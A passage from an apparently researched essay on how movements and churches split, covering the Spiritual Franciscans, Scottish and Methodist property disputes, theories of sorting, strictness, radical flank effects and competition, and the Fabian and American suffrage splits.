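| Ireland, 1922–23 | Partly | Partly | Both | Partly | British threat | Yes |
| Ireland, 1926 | No | No | No | No | No | No |

These scores involve judgement, particularly in the first column. Each prize could be shared, since the French shared power in committees, the Irish divided barracks and planned a coalition, and the Bolsheviks had briefly governed with another socialist party. This supports Powell's view that the real obstacle is trust.

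The clearest difference between the peaceful splits and the violent ones is that the violent ones lacked an outside authority. The Russian exiles and Sinn Féin in 1926 split peacefully, and in both cases the factions lived under governments that neither side controlled. Ireland in 1922 complicates this, because Britain was powerful enough to restrain both sides but was a party to the dispute and pushed one of them to attack. An outside authority therefore has to be reasonably impartial as well as strong to keep a split peaceful.

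Once one side controls the state, fewer people seem to die if the losers can leave safely. The Bolsheviks let leading Mensheviks emigrate, and most of them survived, while French deputies who went before the Tribunal in 1793–94 almost never did. War is less consistently linked to the violence. It helped bring about the French emergency laws, but the purges there continued as the danger receded, and the attack on Kronstadt came after the main White armies had lost.

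Six splits in three famous revolutions can't show how much each condition contributes, especially because all five conditions were absent in Ireland in 1926. But they are evidence against explaining the violence by doctrine or character alone. De Valera was on the losing side of both votes in the Irish movement, but civil war followed only the vote that had divided an army.

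## Churches and religious orders: punishment, secession and property

In the Russian and Irish splits that stayed peaceful, the losers could leave and neither side controlled the courts. Church history offers many more cases to check this against. It also includes disputes over property, which hardly arose among revolutionaries, since a congregation that leaves usually wants to keep its building.

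### The Spiritual Franciscans

Francis of Assisi wanted his friars to live in complete poverty. The rule that Pope Honorius III approved in 1223 barred them from accepting money or owning anything, even as a group. But within eighty years the order included professors, inquisitors, bishops and a pope, and had large churches, libraries and stores of food. The papacy made this property lawful by owning it and letting the friars use it.

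Most friars accepted the arrangement, since preachers in a city needed books and somewhere to preach. A minority, the Spirituals, thought it made the vow meaningless. Peter John Olivi, a theologian from southern France, argued that friars had vowed to use little as well as to own nothing. His opponents agreed that friars ought to live simply but denied that they had vowed to. Breaking a vow was a mortal sin, so if Olivi was right, many of his superiors were in danger of damnation.

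Some Spirituals would have been content to leave the order. In 1294 Celestine V let a group of Italian friars keep the strict rule as a separate body, but he resigned within months and his successor revoked the permission. In 1312 Clement V issued a compromise on how friars should live but refused to divide the order. After his death, Spirituals in Narbonne and Béziers took over the friaries there with the help of townspeople and drove out their superiors.

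John XXII became pope in 1316 and summoned these friars to Avignon. In October 1317 he ruled that superiors could decide how poor a friar's clothes should be and whether a house might store grain and wine. He wrote that poverty was a great good, but that chastity was greater and obedience the greatest. Most of the friars eventually gave way. A Franciscan inquisitor condemned four who did not, and the authorities at Marseille burned them on 7 May 1318. John thought no order could function if each friar decided which commands violated his vow, while the four men believed that not even a pope could order them to break a promise to God.

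Two of the five conditions for violence were present. A friar who left without permission was a fugitive from his vows, and the pope was both a party to the dispute and its final judge. Those who escaped mostly had somewhere to go. John let Ubertino da Casale, one of the best-known Spirituals, transfer to the Benedictines in 1317, although he also had powerful patrons who may have saved him. Lay followers of the Spirituals had neither patrons nor another order to join. They honoured the four friars as martyrs, and inquisitors burned roughly a hundred of these followers over the next decade or so.

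John then turned on the order's leaders. In 1322 he gave up the papacy's ownership of most of the friars' goods, asking who could believe that it owned every egg and piece of cheese they ate. The order's general chapter had just affirmed that Christ and the apostles owned nothing, and the next year John declared that view heresy. Michael of Cesena, the head of the order, was like de Valera a pragmatist in one dispute and a purist in another. He had helped John against the Spirituals, but in 1328 he fled to the Holy Roman Emperor, who was at war with the pope. The emperor's protection kept him alive, and Michael spent the rest of his life calling John a heretic.

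The order later allowed strict poverty again. In 1368 it let a friar named Paolo Trinci live by the original rule at a remote hermitage. His followers, the Observants, accepted the obedience that the Spirituals had refused, and in 1517 Leo X made them a separate branch that took precedence over the rest.

### The Disruption of 1843

The law protected the Church of Scotland's income as the national church, and it gave local landowners, known as patrons, the right to choose parish ministers. In 1834 the church's evangelical party won control of its General Assembly and gave male heads of families a veto over the patron's choice. At Auchterarder, more than 280 of the 330 entitled to object did so, but the patron's candidate went to court and won. The House of Lords confirmed in 1839 that the church had no power to grant such a veto. The evangelicals took this to mean that the state was governing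 the church. Their opponents replied that a church that took the benefits of establishment had to accept the law that came with them.

On 18 May 1843 the evangelicals walked out of the General Assembly in Edinburgh and founded the Free Church of Scotland, led by the theologian Thomas Chalmers. More than 450 of about 1,200 ministers left. They gave up their churches, their houses and stipends worth over £100,000 a year in total.

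Chalmers had prepared for this by setting up a central fund that collected money from every congregation and paid ministers an equal share, so that rich city parishes supported poor Highland ones. Within about four years the Free Church had built some 700 churches. Some landowners refused to sell it land, and at Strontian the congregation worshipped in a floating church moored in the loch.

The ministers gave up a great deal by leaving, but their choice was far less harsh than the friars'. They kept their freedom and their right to preach, and the same courts that had ruled against them on patronage protected them afterwards. Their sacrifice also made their sincerity hard to doubt, which probably helped them raise money.

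Parliament abolished patronage in 1874 and recognised the Church of Scotland's independence in spiritual matters in 1921. The ministers who had stayed saw their church gain much of what the others had wanted when they left. The church might not have gained it if more than a third of its clergy had not left.

### The House of Lords chooses the minority

The founders of the Free Church objected to state control but still thought the state had a duty to support true religion. Chalmers told its first assembly, "we are not Voluntaries", the name for people who thought churches should depend on gifts alone. By 1900 most members no longer considered belief in the state's duty essential. The Free Church voted by 643 to 27 to unite with the United Presbyterians, who were largely Voluntaries, and the new United Free Church left the question open. Fewer than thirty ministers, mostly in the Highlands,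 stayed out and claimed all the Free Church's property.

The Free Church had itself been strict about keeping its buildings. In 1893 Donald Macdonald, the minister at Shieldaig, left in protest at a looser reading of the church's creed, and the church evicted him. His biographer complained that the Assembly had given Macdonald's people the church and house in 1877 for their faithful adherence to Free Church principles, and took them away in 1893 for the same reason.

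The minority lost in the Scottish courts and appealed to the House of Lords. The Lords heard the case, *Free Church of Scotland v Overtoun*, twice because a judge died before the first panel gave judgment. At the time, people believed the first panel had split evenly, which would have left the property with the majority. In August 1904 the second panel found for the minority by five to two.

The majority judges reasoned in three steps:

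1. Donors had given money to the Free Church to support particular principles, so the church held it on trust for those principles.
2. When the members of such a body divide, a court must find out what the principles were at the time of the gifts, using the founding documents and what the founders said.
3. The property belongs to whoever still holds those principles, however few they are, unless the founding terms let a majority change them.

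Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, relied on Chalmers's speech to show that the state's duty to religion was one of these principles. He found nothing in the founding documents that allowed the General Assembly to drop it. The two dissenting judges thought that a church which had given up so much to govern itself must have kept the power to revise its teaching. Both readings are defensible, because the founders had been purists about both independence and doctrine, and sixty years later the two commitments conflicted.

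The judgment gave a few dozen congregations about a thousand churches, three colleges and a network of foreign missions, which they could not run. Parliament appointed a commission and in 1905 passed the Churches (Scotland) Act, under which commissioners divided the property according to what each side could use. A local church went to the minority if at least a third of its people had stayed out of the union. Most of the rest went to the United Free Church.

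Parliament decided that donors' purposes also fail when property stands empty, without disputing the Lords' view of which side had kept the original doctrine. The United Free Church responded in 1906 by formally declaring its right to alter its doctrine. Founders can spare a court from guessing by writing down who may amend the aims, and how. The rule about gifts for a purpose also matters for OpenAI's charitable assets.

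### The Episcopal lawsuits

In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges cannot award property by deciding whether a church has departed from its doctrine, as the judges in the Scottish case did, because that is a religious question. Ten years later it allowed states to apply "neutral principles", which means reading deeds, charters and church rules like any other legal documents. A denomination could then protect its claim to parish property by writing it into those documents. The Episcopal Church did this in 1979 with a rule called the Dennis Canon, which, according to Christianity Today, it believes gives it rights over all its parishes' property.

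After the Episcopal Church consecrated an openly gay bishop in 2003, conservative parishes began to leave, and five dioceses followed. The departing side won property lawsuits in Texas and Illinois and lost them in New York, Virginia and California, according to Anglican Ink's *Episcopal legal expenses estimated at $52 million as Anglicans receive payout* (2021). In Pittsburgh the two sides negotiated a settlement that benefited both.

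Much of the argument was about what parishes had promised. In a Christianity Today report, Rayford High, who led the Fort Worth Episcopalians loyal to the national church, said parishes had received their buildings because they agreed to abide by its rules. A lawyer for the departing diocese answered that they had never agreed to the Dennis Canon and that Texas law would have let them revoke such an agreement anyway.

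In 2006 Jack Iker, then the bishop of Fort Worth, asked how the sides could have "an amicable divorce", as Texas Standard recalled, but they spent twelve years in court. Two bodies called themselves the Episcopal Diocese of Fort Worth, and each claimed about 60 church properties worth more than $100 million, according to WORLD's *Anglicans and a Supreme Court victory in North Texas*. The Texas Supreme Court (2020) held that, under the governing documents, the faction that had withdrawn from the national church was the diocese. Six congregations still loyal to the national church prepared to give up their buildings, according to Episcopal News Service's *Fort Worth Episcopalians look to future* (2021).

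The two sides in South Carolina might have avoided most of their lawsuit if the departing diocese had accepted the Episcopal Church's offer to let its parishes keep their buildings in exchange for the diocese's intellectual property. Christianity Today reported that in 2017 the state's supreme court left only seven of the diocese's churches with rights to their property. A lower court later ruled for the parishes, and the two dioceses settled in 2022. Faulkner writes in *South Carolina* that they had been in litigation for nearly ten years over property worth an estimated $500 million.

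The lawyer A. S. Haley estimated the Episcopal Church's legal costs at $52 million, including loans to dioceses and projected spending. About $35 million of that came from the church's accounts for 2000 to 2015 and covered all its legal work, not just these suits. About eleven departing Virginia parishes had spent $2.1 million on their case by June 2008, according to The Washington Times (2008), and they later lost.

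These separations were orderly, but the courts didn't make leaving cheap or friendly. Judges in different states interpreted much the same church rule differently, so each side could reasonably expect to win. In Fearon's model, such expectations make a settlement harder to reach.

### Paragraph 2553

The United Methodist Church tried to set the terms of leaving in advance. John Wesley, Methodism's founder, introduced a trust clause under which local churches hold their property for the whole denomination. In 2019 a special General Conference, the denomination's lawmaking assembly, voted 438 to 384 to reinforce its bans on same-sex weddings and openly gay clergy, according to UM News. It then created a temporary exception to the trust clause so that local churches could leave with their property.

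Under Paragraph 2553 of the United Methodist Church's *Book of Discipline*, a congregation could leave with its property for reasons of conscience about homosexuality. It had to meet these conditions by the end of 2023:

- Two-thirds of the members present at a church meeting had to vote to leave.
- The congregation had to pay any unpaid dues to the denomination for the past twelve months, and another twelve months' dues on top.
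- It also had to pay its share of the regional body's unfunded pension obligations, and settle or take over its other debts.
- The regional body, called an annual conference, had to approve the departure by a simple majority.

The New Mexico Conference's *Discernment Workbook* (2022) gives the example of a church with an income of $200,000 and dues of 8 percent, or $16,000 a year. If the church was up to date on its dues, it would pay $16,000 plus its pension share.

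The paragraph avoided ruling on who had kept the faith. It presumed that a departing congregation still shared "common religious bonds and convictions" with the denomination unless the congregation resolved otherwise, and it let the congregation keep using the denomination's pension plans.

More than 7,600 congregations left, about a quarter of the total in the United States. Most were conservative, and they left even though their side had won the vote in 2019, because many American clergy and conferences refused to enforce the bans and conservatives expected a later conference to repeal them. In early 2020 leaders of several camps agreed on a plan to divide the denomination and give the conservatives $25 million, but the pandemic postponed the vote on it, so congregations that wanted to leave used Paragraph 2553.

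Some regional bodies added their own conditions, as the rules allowed. Northwest Texas lost 81 percent of its churches and Western Pennsylvania 38 percent, while neighbouring West Virginia lost 2 percent, according to the Lewis Center for Church Leadership's *Disaffiliating United Methodist Churches, 2019-2023* (2024). Differences of opinion may explain part of the gap, but the terms probably explain some of it too. Some churches sued after West Virginia's conference refused to release them, and a judge dismissed their case partly because the rules let the conference approve or reject each departure, according to Juicy Ecumenism's *West Virginia Methodist Lawsuit Dismissed, Appealed* (2026). In North Carolina, 36 congregations sued to leave on their own terms, lost, and then agreed to leave under Paragraph 2553, Christianity Today (2023) reported. Because judges declined to improve on the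 published terms, churches had little reason to hold out for better ones.

Sutton and Chaves suspected that mergers make later schisms more likely, and the Lewis Center's findings are consistent with this. The southern and south-central regions, most of which belonged to a separate southern church until a merger in 1939, had 52 percent of the congregations but 71 percent of the departures. These regions are also conservative, so the old boundary may not have contributed to the departures.

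The low price seems to have affected who left. In 1843 the departing Scottish ministers gave up their livings and all joined one new church. According to the Lewis Center, only about half of the departing Methodist congregations appear to have joined another denomination. The center also heard reasons for leaving that had little to do with sexuality, such as wanting independence or lower dues. One member asked a meeting, "Where can you get $1.5 million in property for $25,000?" The center, which belongs to a United Methodist seminary, didn't survey the congregations, so it can't show how common such motives were. But when leaving is cheap, some people will probably leave for reasons other than the one in the rules.

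But easier terms for leaving don't necessarily lead to more departures. A larger share of the Scottish clergy left, though they gave up far more to do so, while the Lewis Center puts comparable losses in recent Lutheran and Presbyterian divisions at under 10 percent.

### The two Methodist churches by 2026

Conservatives launched the Global Methodist Church in May 2022. In the weeks before, Christianity Today (2022) reported hopes that the two sides could part without litigation and without seeing "one another as enemies". The new church grew from 17 congregations to 6,000 by October 2025, more than half of them from the United Methodists (WORLD, *Global Methodist Church membership grows to 6,000 churches*), and passed 7,000 worldwide early in 2026 (Hallels, 2026). At a conference in Johannesburg that ended in September 2026, it adopted new articles of faith and elected eight bishops (Christianity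 Daily, *Global Methodist Church Adopts Articles of Faith, Elects Eight Bishops*, 2026).

The United Methodists removed their bans on same-sex marriage and gay clergy in 2024, after many of the bans' supporters had left. They had 3.81 million American members in 2025, down from 3.99 million the year before, according to Christianity Daily's *United Methodist Church Sees US Membership Decline by 174,000 in 2025* (2026). Around 2020 they had about 6.3 million. The congregations that left took roughly 1.5 million members with them, so about a million of the loss has other causes, such as deaths, individual departures and corrections to the rolls. Congregation closures fell from 960 in 2024 to 540 in 2025.

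Paragraph 2553 expired before it could apply outside the United States, so congregations elsewhere had no agreed way to leave with their property. *Why Africa matters to the United Methodist Church after major upheaval* (2025) describes the split's effects in Africa and elsewhere and reports that the tension sometimes led to violence. The lack of an agreed exit may help explain the violence, but so could local politics and weaker courts.

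In 2024 the General Conference voted by 519 to 203 to delete the paragraph. According to the United Methodist Church's *Ending disaffiliation*, another 200 congregations left that year under a replacement that some regional bodies had improvised, but the denomination's highest court struck down the replacement in October. Members can still leave as individuals, but they can't take the church building.

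Highland Park, a Dallas congregation with more than 15,000 members, is testing that rule. In 2022 its council removed every reference to the denomination from its legal documents. The regional conference found out in 2025 and sued in August 2026, according to UM News' *Conference sues its largest congregation*. The church's senior minister, Matt Tuggle, said the changes followed guidance from Texas court decisions in 2020, the year of the Fort Worth ruling. Unlike the Fort Worth diocese, Highland Park belonged to a denomination whose trust clause American courts have repeatedly upheld.

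Members of Highland Park, a United Methodist megachurch in Dallas, voted overwhelmingly in October to leave the denomination (CBN News, *Dallas Megachurch Votes to Leave United Methodist Church Amid Legal Dispute*, 2026). The bishop called the vote invalid under church law and appointed a new pastor for those who wanted to stay (UM News, *Bishop names new pastor to Highland Park*, 2026). On 12 November the departing church asked a judge to stop the loyal members from calling themselves Highland Park. The judge wanted more time to decide, and the loyal members arranged to worship at a nearby university (UM News, *Debate heats up over Highland Park name*, 2026).

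In December 2022 the Texas Conference, which covers the Houston area, let 294 congregations leave with their property in a single session. Highland Park could have applied to its own conference on similar terms. Its council rewrote the documents while that option was still available, so losing the option doesn't fully explain the lawsuit. But by the time the two sides came into dispute, there was no longer a published price for leaving that either could accept.

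## How a split changes what each side stands for

A split can change an organisation's position a great deal even if nobody is persuaded. The United Methodists narrowly reinforced their ban on gay clergy in 2019, then voted 692 to 51 to remove it in 2024. Many of the ban's supporters had left in between, so few delegates may have changed their minds. Departures probably don't explain the whole swing, because American conferences had begun to elect more liberal delegates before most of the departing congregations left.

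### Sorting

A split can change a movement's average position without changing any member's views. Suppose a movement has nine members, one at each point on a scale of unwillingness to compromise from 1 to 9. Their average is 5. If the members at 1, 2 and 3 leave, the average among the rest rises to 6.5. If those at 7, 8 and 9 leave instead, it falls to 3.5, and the group they form has an average of 8.

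A departure also changes who seems extreme. After the three most moderate members leave, the member at 4 goes from one point below the average to 2.5 points below it. If that member and the one at 5 then lose patience and leave, the average rises again, to 7.5.

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that a group hit by a scandal or a failure first loses its sceptics, who had been restraining the other members. He compared this to the way physicists cool a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. When Ayn Rand's followers learned of her affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many left with Branden, and those who stayed were mostly the ones who believed in her most. Yudkowsky advised groups to be slow to expel dissenters, because each expulsion turns somebody else into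 the outlier.

The people who stay may then change their minds as well. When people who broadly agree discuss a subject, they often end up more confident and more extreme, even if they exchange little information.

Yudkowsky's examples are anecdotes, and critics have since challenged the best-known case behind the essay. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group near Chicago whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. According to the book, when neither arrived, the committed members kept their beliefs and began to seek converts. Festinger thought that people who have given up a lot for a belief can't bear to admit they were wrong. Yudkowsky suggested another explanation, that doubters had left the group, and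 noted that one member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land.

The failed prophecy may not have been what led the group to seek converts. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date. After the prophecy failed, Martin disowned it and the group dissolved. Riecken, whom members revered as "Brother Henry", had also helped bring about the events he was observing. On the night of the failure, he told members he had doubts, then came back into the house and announced that he had overcome them. Martin then began writing the message that explained why the flood hadn't come.

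Later studies of other groups are a more serious problem for Yudkowsky's argument. Kelly cites a study of a Baha'i group in which a failed prediction reduced membership, conviction and enthusiasm. Sorting should leave a smaller group with stronger average conviction, so the loss of faith among those who stayed must have outweighed that effect. The arithmetic of sorting is sound, but it describes a real group only if the moderates leave first and the rest keep their conviction. That is more likely in a political split than after a failed prophecy, because a political split rarely proves either side wrong.

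### Strictness

A purist group that has lost its moderates is free to demand more of its members. In *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that such demands can strengthen a group, which helps explain why people join churches that forbid ordinary pleasures or require odd clothes and diets. Much of what a church offers comes from the other members' effort, so people who turn up without contributing make it worse for everyone. Strict rules keep these free riders out and make those who stay more active by closing off other uses of their time.

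Suppose a church has 50 committed members who each put in 10 hours a week and 50 casual members who each put in 2. Each person gets a benefit equal to the average effort, which is 6. The casual members could get only 4 elsewhere, so they stay.

The church then forbids its members to join other clubs. The committed members lose only 3, because they had little time for clubs anyway, but the casual members would lose 7, so they leave. Average effort rises to 10, so the committed members now get 10 − 3 = 7. They are better off than before, even though the rule's only direct effect on them was a loss. A casual member who came back would get about 10 − 7 = 3, which is less than 4.

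The example also shows the limits of strictness. The church's total effort falls from 600 hours a week to 500, and a burden of more than 4 on the committed members would leave them worse off too. Iannaccone accepted that a church can be too strict, and that the right level of strictness changes with the surrounding society.

He supported the argument with American survey data, in which members of stricter denominations attended and gave more. But those denominations also teach different things, and a vivid belief in hell might raise attendance even without strict rules about dress. The sociologist Gerald Marwell called his 1996 reply *We Still Don't Know If Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why*. The argument also may not apply outside religion. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) studied 83 nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious communes with more demanding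 requirements lasted longer, but they found no such pattern among secular ones.

The Sinn Féin members who stayed when de Valera left in 1926 kept the rule against sitting in the Dáil. At the election of June 1927 they won 5 seats and his new party won 44. The rule protected a founding commitment by putting off almost everyone who might have wanted to change it, but it also put off most voters. If Zald and Ash were right that demanding organisations produce more factions, such a group is also likely to split again.

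### Radical flanks

The two sides of a split still affect each other through what outsiders think of them. A movement's radical wing can increase or reduce support for its moderate wing, which is known as a radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, explains that whether a group counts as radical or moderate depends on how legitimate its aims, language and tactics seem to outsiders. A purist who refuses every compromise but only writes letters may therefore not count as a radical.

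In a 1988 book, Haines tracked the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. Donations to the moderate groups grew from 1957, while two of the more radical groups, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality, lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had made white donors keener to support the moderates.

The data are poor, though. Morgan (1990) pointed out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46 percent of the income figures were estimates or missing. Haines also argued that the Black Panthers and Black Muslims had made moderates more acceptable, but he left both out of the income analysis. Donations to the whole movement rose sharply in the 1960s, so the moderates might have gained a good deal even without radicals.

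Experiments can separate these explanations. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants first read about one invented group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied independently, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better farm conditions or an end to all use of animals. It either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and threw blood over delivery trucks. The second experiment had a similar design but was about the climate movement.

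Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2, on a different scale, in the second. Both gains are small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the first experiment, support for the group that used radical tactics fell from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the size of the moderates' gain.

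Purists who stick to lawful methods are therefore unlikely to make the pragmatists look reasonable through their demands alone. But participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, probably favours a contrast between them. They also suggest that moderates would gain more if they openly disowned the radicals, and less if opponents persuaded the public that the two were one group. A formal split might help moderates disown the radicals and make it harder for opponents to portray the two as one group.

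*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test on a real protest. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, had the same 1,415 people surveyed before and after. A one-point rise in a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 points more support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth and 0.14 points more identification with it.

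These effects are tiny. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, which on these estimates accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The study also had no control group. A United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time, and people who followed that news closely may have heard more about both groups. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not significantly linked to support for climate policies, and the estimate was slightly negative.

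Other results conflict. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical flank raised support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but only lowered support for the radicals in an American one with 455. An experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French people found no gain for a moderate climate group. According to *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, reading about extreme protests also made people less willing to support climate policies, and the drop was larger for more extreme protests. But Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies in which disruptive protest hurt the activists' image without reducing support for the wider movement.

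The newest evidence suggests that the flank effect is brief and depends on the audience. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight German news outlets. After a month of heavier coverage of the radical group Last Generation, articles became more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future, as did comments in left-leaning outlets, while comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. The moderates gained nothing over longer periods. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty write in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) that surveys around real events support the flank effect only "to a very small extent", which seems fair.

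### Competition

Two successors often want the same members, donors or customers. In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling showed why such rivals may grow alike. Suppose the nine people from the sorting example each join the nearer of two organisations, one at 3 and the other at 7. Each organisation gets four members, and the person at 5 could join either. If the first organisation moves to 6, it wins everyone from 1 to 6. The second has the same reason to move inwards, and both end up at 5.

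Competition pulls both successors away from the founding aim if the founders stood at 8, but back towards it if they stood at 5. The people at the ends have no better organisation to join, but they can still influence the one they are in by refusing to work for it or fighting to take it over. Hirschman saw Goldwater's nomination in 1964 as an example of how much influence such people can have.

Whether competition between the two sides lowers their standards depends on what supporters can see. Suppose keeping a founding safeguard costs each organisation 10 a year. If donors can't tell who keeps it, an organisation that drops it has 10 more to spend on recruiting, and its rival must follow or shrink, even if both would rather have kept the safeguard. But if donors can tell, and move 15 of their support to whoever keeps it, the safeguard brings in more than it costs and the rival has to copy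 it. Rival AI labs face the same choice. Independent inspection can therefore matter more than either side's sincerity, because it lets supporters see who keeps the safeguard.

Ireland had a useful kind of political competition. By the time Fine Gael's coalition declared the republic in 1949, the party was competing with de Valera for voters who wanted one and governing with a newer republican party.

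Few studies have directly tested successor organisations, but the nearest evidence suggests that groups in a crowded movement can also become more different from each other. Groups that specialise don't need to compete for the same supporters. *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* (Olzak and Ryo, 2007) found that the number of black civil rights organisations helped explain how varied their goals and tactics were. Protest was more common when goals were more varied, and the movement was more likely to get the policy it wanted when tactics were more varied.

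Dependence on one large donor can change an organisation's aims even when it has no rival. After 1930 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) shifted its focus from racial violence to segregated schools. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis traces this shift to the NAACP's biggest funder, the Garland Fund. After a split, two groups seeking money from the same donor could both change in this way and look as if they were copying each other.

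### What to expect from the three tests

The four processes would have different effects on whether the written commitments stand, whether people keep them when that requires sacrifice, and whether the movement achieves its goals.

| Process | Written commitments | Conduct at a cost | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Safer on the purist side, easier to amend on the pragmatist side | Each side acts more as its remaining members wish | Less internal obstruction, but fewer people |
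| Strictness | Safe, since few who would change them join | Strongest here | Poor where success needs large numbers |
| Radical flank | No direct effect | Moderates may concede more to distance themselves from radicals | Perhaps a small, brief gain for moderates, from tactics rather than demands |
| Competition | Often stay on paper, because both sides claim to be the heirs | Worse if supporters can't check it, better if they can | Better if the two use different methods |

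Timing can help distinguish sorting from competition. If sorting changes an organisation's position, the shift should come soon after people leave, and those who remain should have held the new view all along. If competition changes it, the shift can come years later, should follow a rival's move or a funder's demand, and may contradict what most members still say they believe.

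## Reform movements that separated without violence

Revolutionaries fought over armies and churches fought over buildings, but reform movements usually have little of either, so their splits show more clearly how separation affects a movement's aims. British ethical socialists and American suffragists split long before they could win what they wanted, while the German Greens and free software programmers split when success was much closer.

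### The Fellowship of the New Life and the Fabians

On 24 October 1883, sixteen people met in a stockbroker's London lodgings to discuss the ideas of Thomas Davidson, a Scottish philosopher who wanted people to lead a higher life together. Two weeks later they agreed to aim at "the reconstruction of Society in accordance with the highest moral possibilities". They did not say whether to begin with society or with themselves. At the next meeting they declared that economic competition made a few people comfortable at the expense of the many. According to the minutes, this was a material aim and a statement of the spiritual one should come before it, but nobody could work out how to word that statement.

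In December 1883 a Dr Burns-Gibson proposed a Fellowship of the New Life, devoted to "the cultivation of a perfect character in each and all". Nine people signed the proposal and said they would go ahead with it whatever the majority decided. On 4 January 1884 those at the meeting voted 10 to 4 for a looser plan and named their group the Fabian Society.

Edward Pease, the host, thought there had scarcely been a division of opinion. Everyone present joined the new society, and some people belonged to both bodies for years. Ramsay MacDonald, later Britain's first Labour prime minister, was the Fellowship's honorary secretary in 1892–93 and joined the Fabian executive in 1894. Bernard Shaw, who first attended that May, described a sharper break. In *The Fabian Society*, a paper he read in 1892, he called it a "schism" and joked that the revolution "would have to wait an unreasonably long time"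 if the members had to become perfect first.

The Fellowship kept its aim of perfecting everybody's character and stayed small. In 1896 it had 115 members and an income of £48. It tried a shared house in Bloomsbury, where the residents quarrelled, and ran a kindergarten and a small printing business. Its members also helped the writer Edward Carpenter and the teacher Cecil Reddie plan Abbotsholme, a progressive school that opened in 1889, according to Past Tense's *Today in mystic socialist history* (2017). In 1898 the Fellowship decided that its work was done and dissolved.

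The Fabians chose to work through other people's organisations, at first mainly the Liberal Party, though they sometimes angered their allies. In 1893 they attacked the Liberal government for failing to be a model employer, and called on trade unions to raise £30,000 and run fifty candidates of their own. Several prominent members resigned, and a friendly newspaper turned against the society. But when the Boer War divided the members, they voted 259 to 217 to make no statement about it. The leaders feared that any statement would destroy the society. About fifteen people left, including MacDonald and the future suffragette leader Emmeline Pankhurst.

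According to Sullivan's *Fabianism*, the Fabian Society helped found the Labour Party in 1900, and the Fabian Sidney Webb wrote Clause IV of the party's constitution, which committed Labour to public ownership. The society's *Our history* counts 229 members among the MPs elected in 1945 and traces the idea of a national medical service to a Fabian tract of 1911. The society also takes credit for first recommending that Labour replace Clause IV, which the party did in 1995. Societies tend to overstate their influence in their own histories, but the Fabians and Labour did share members and policies.

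Plough's *Restore the Guilds* argues that democratic socialists never achieved democratic socialism anywhere and built welfare states instead. That seems fair to say of the Fabians too. Their founding resolution called for a society that would secure "the general welfare and happiness" by replacing competition. They contributed a good deal to general welfare but eventually stopped insisting that competition be replaced. The Fellowship's aim may have survived in individual lives, but nobody can measure that.

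Their friendliness proves little, because they had almost nothing to divide. The collection at the founding meeting raised less than a pound.

### Suffrage: a hostile split and a partial reunion

In 1866 American abolitionists and women's rights campaigners founded the American Equal Rights Association to win the vote for everyone, regardless of race or sex. Wendell Phillips had already asked women to wait, saying in 1865 that "this hour belongs to the negro". Phillips took the purist side in the Anti-Slavery Society's quarrel over the Black vote but was a pragmatist about votes for women.

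The proposed Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress approved in February 1869, would bar states from denying the vote because of race but not because of sex. Members had to decide whether to support it. At the association's meeting that May, Frederick Douglass argued that the vote was more urgent for Black people, because mobs were dragging them from their homes and hanging them from lamp-posts. Lucy Stone regretted that the amendment left women out but supported it. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony opposed it, and within days they founded the National Woman Suffrage Association. Stone and her allies founded the rival American Woman Suffrage Association in November.

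Neither side was clearly the purist one, since each gave up half of the founding commitment. Stanton and Anthony rejected any amendment that excluded women. But Stanton also argued that educated white women deserved the vote before Black and immigrant men, and the two had taken money for their newspaper from George Francis Train, a racist Democrat. Stone accepted the exclusion of women for a time to protect the vote for Black men. The split came fifty years before women won a national amendment, but just as the campaign for Black men's suffrage was about to succeed.

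The National pursued a federal amendment and took up divorce and women's pay, while the American concentrated on the vote and worked mainly state by state. The two sides stayed bitter for years. When Stanton, Anthony and Matilda Joslyn Gage began writing a history of the movement, Stone refused to supply an account of her life and objected to one wing writing the history of the other. Anthony acted on her beliefs by voting illegally in the 1872 presidential election, and a judge fined her $100, which she never paid.

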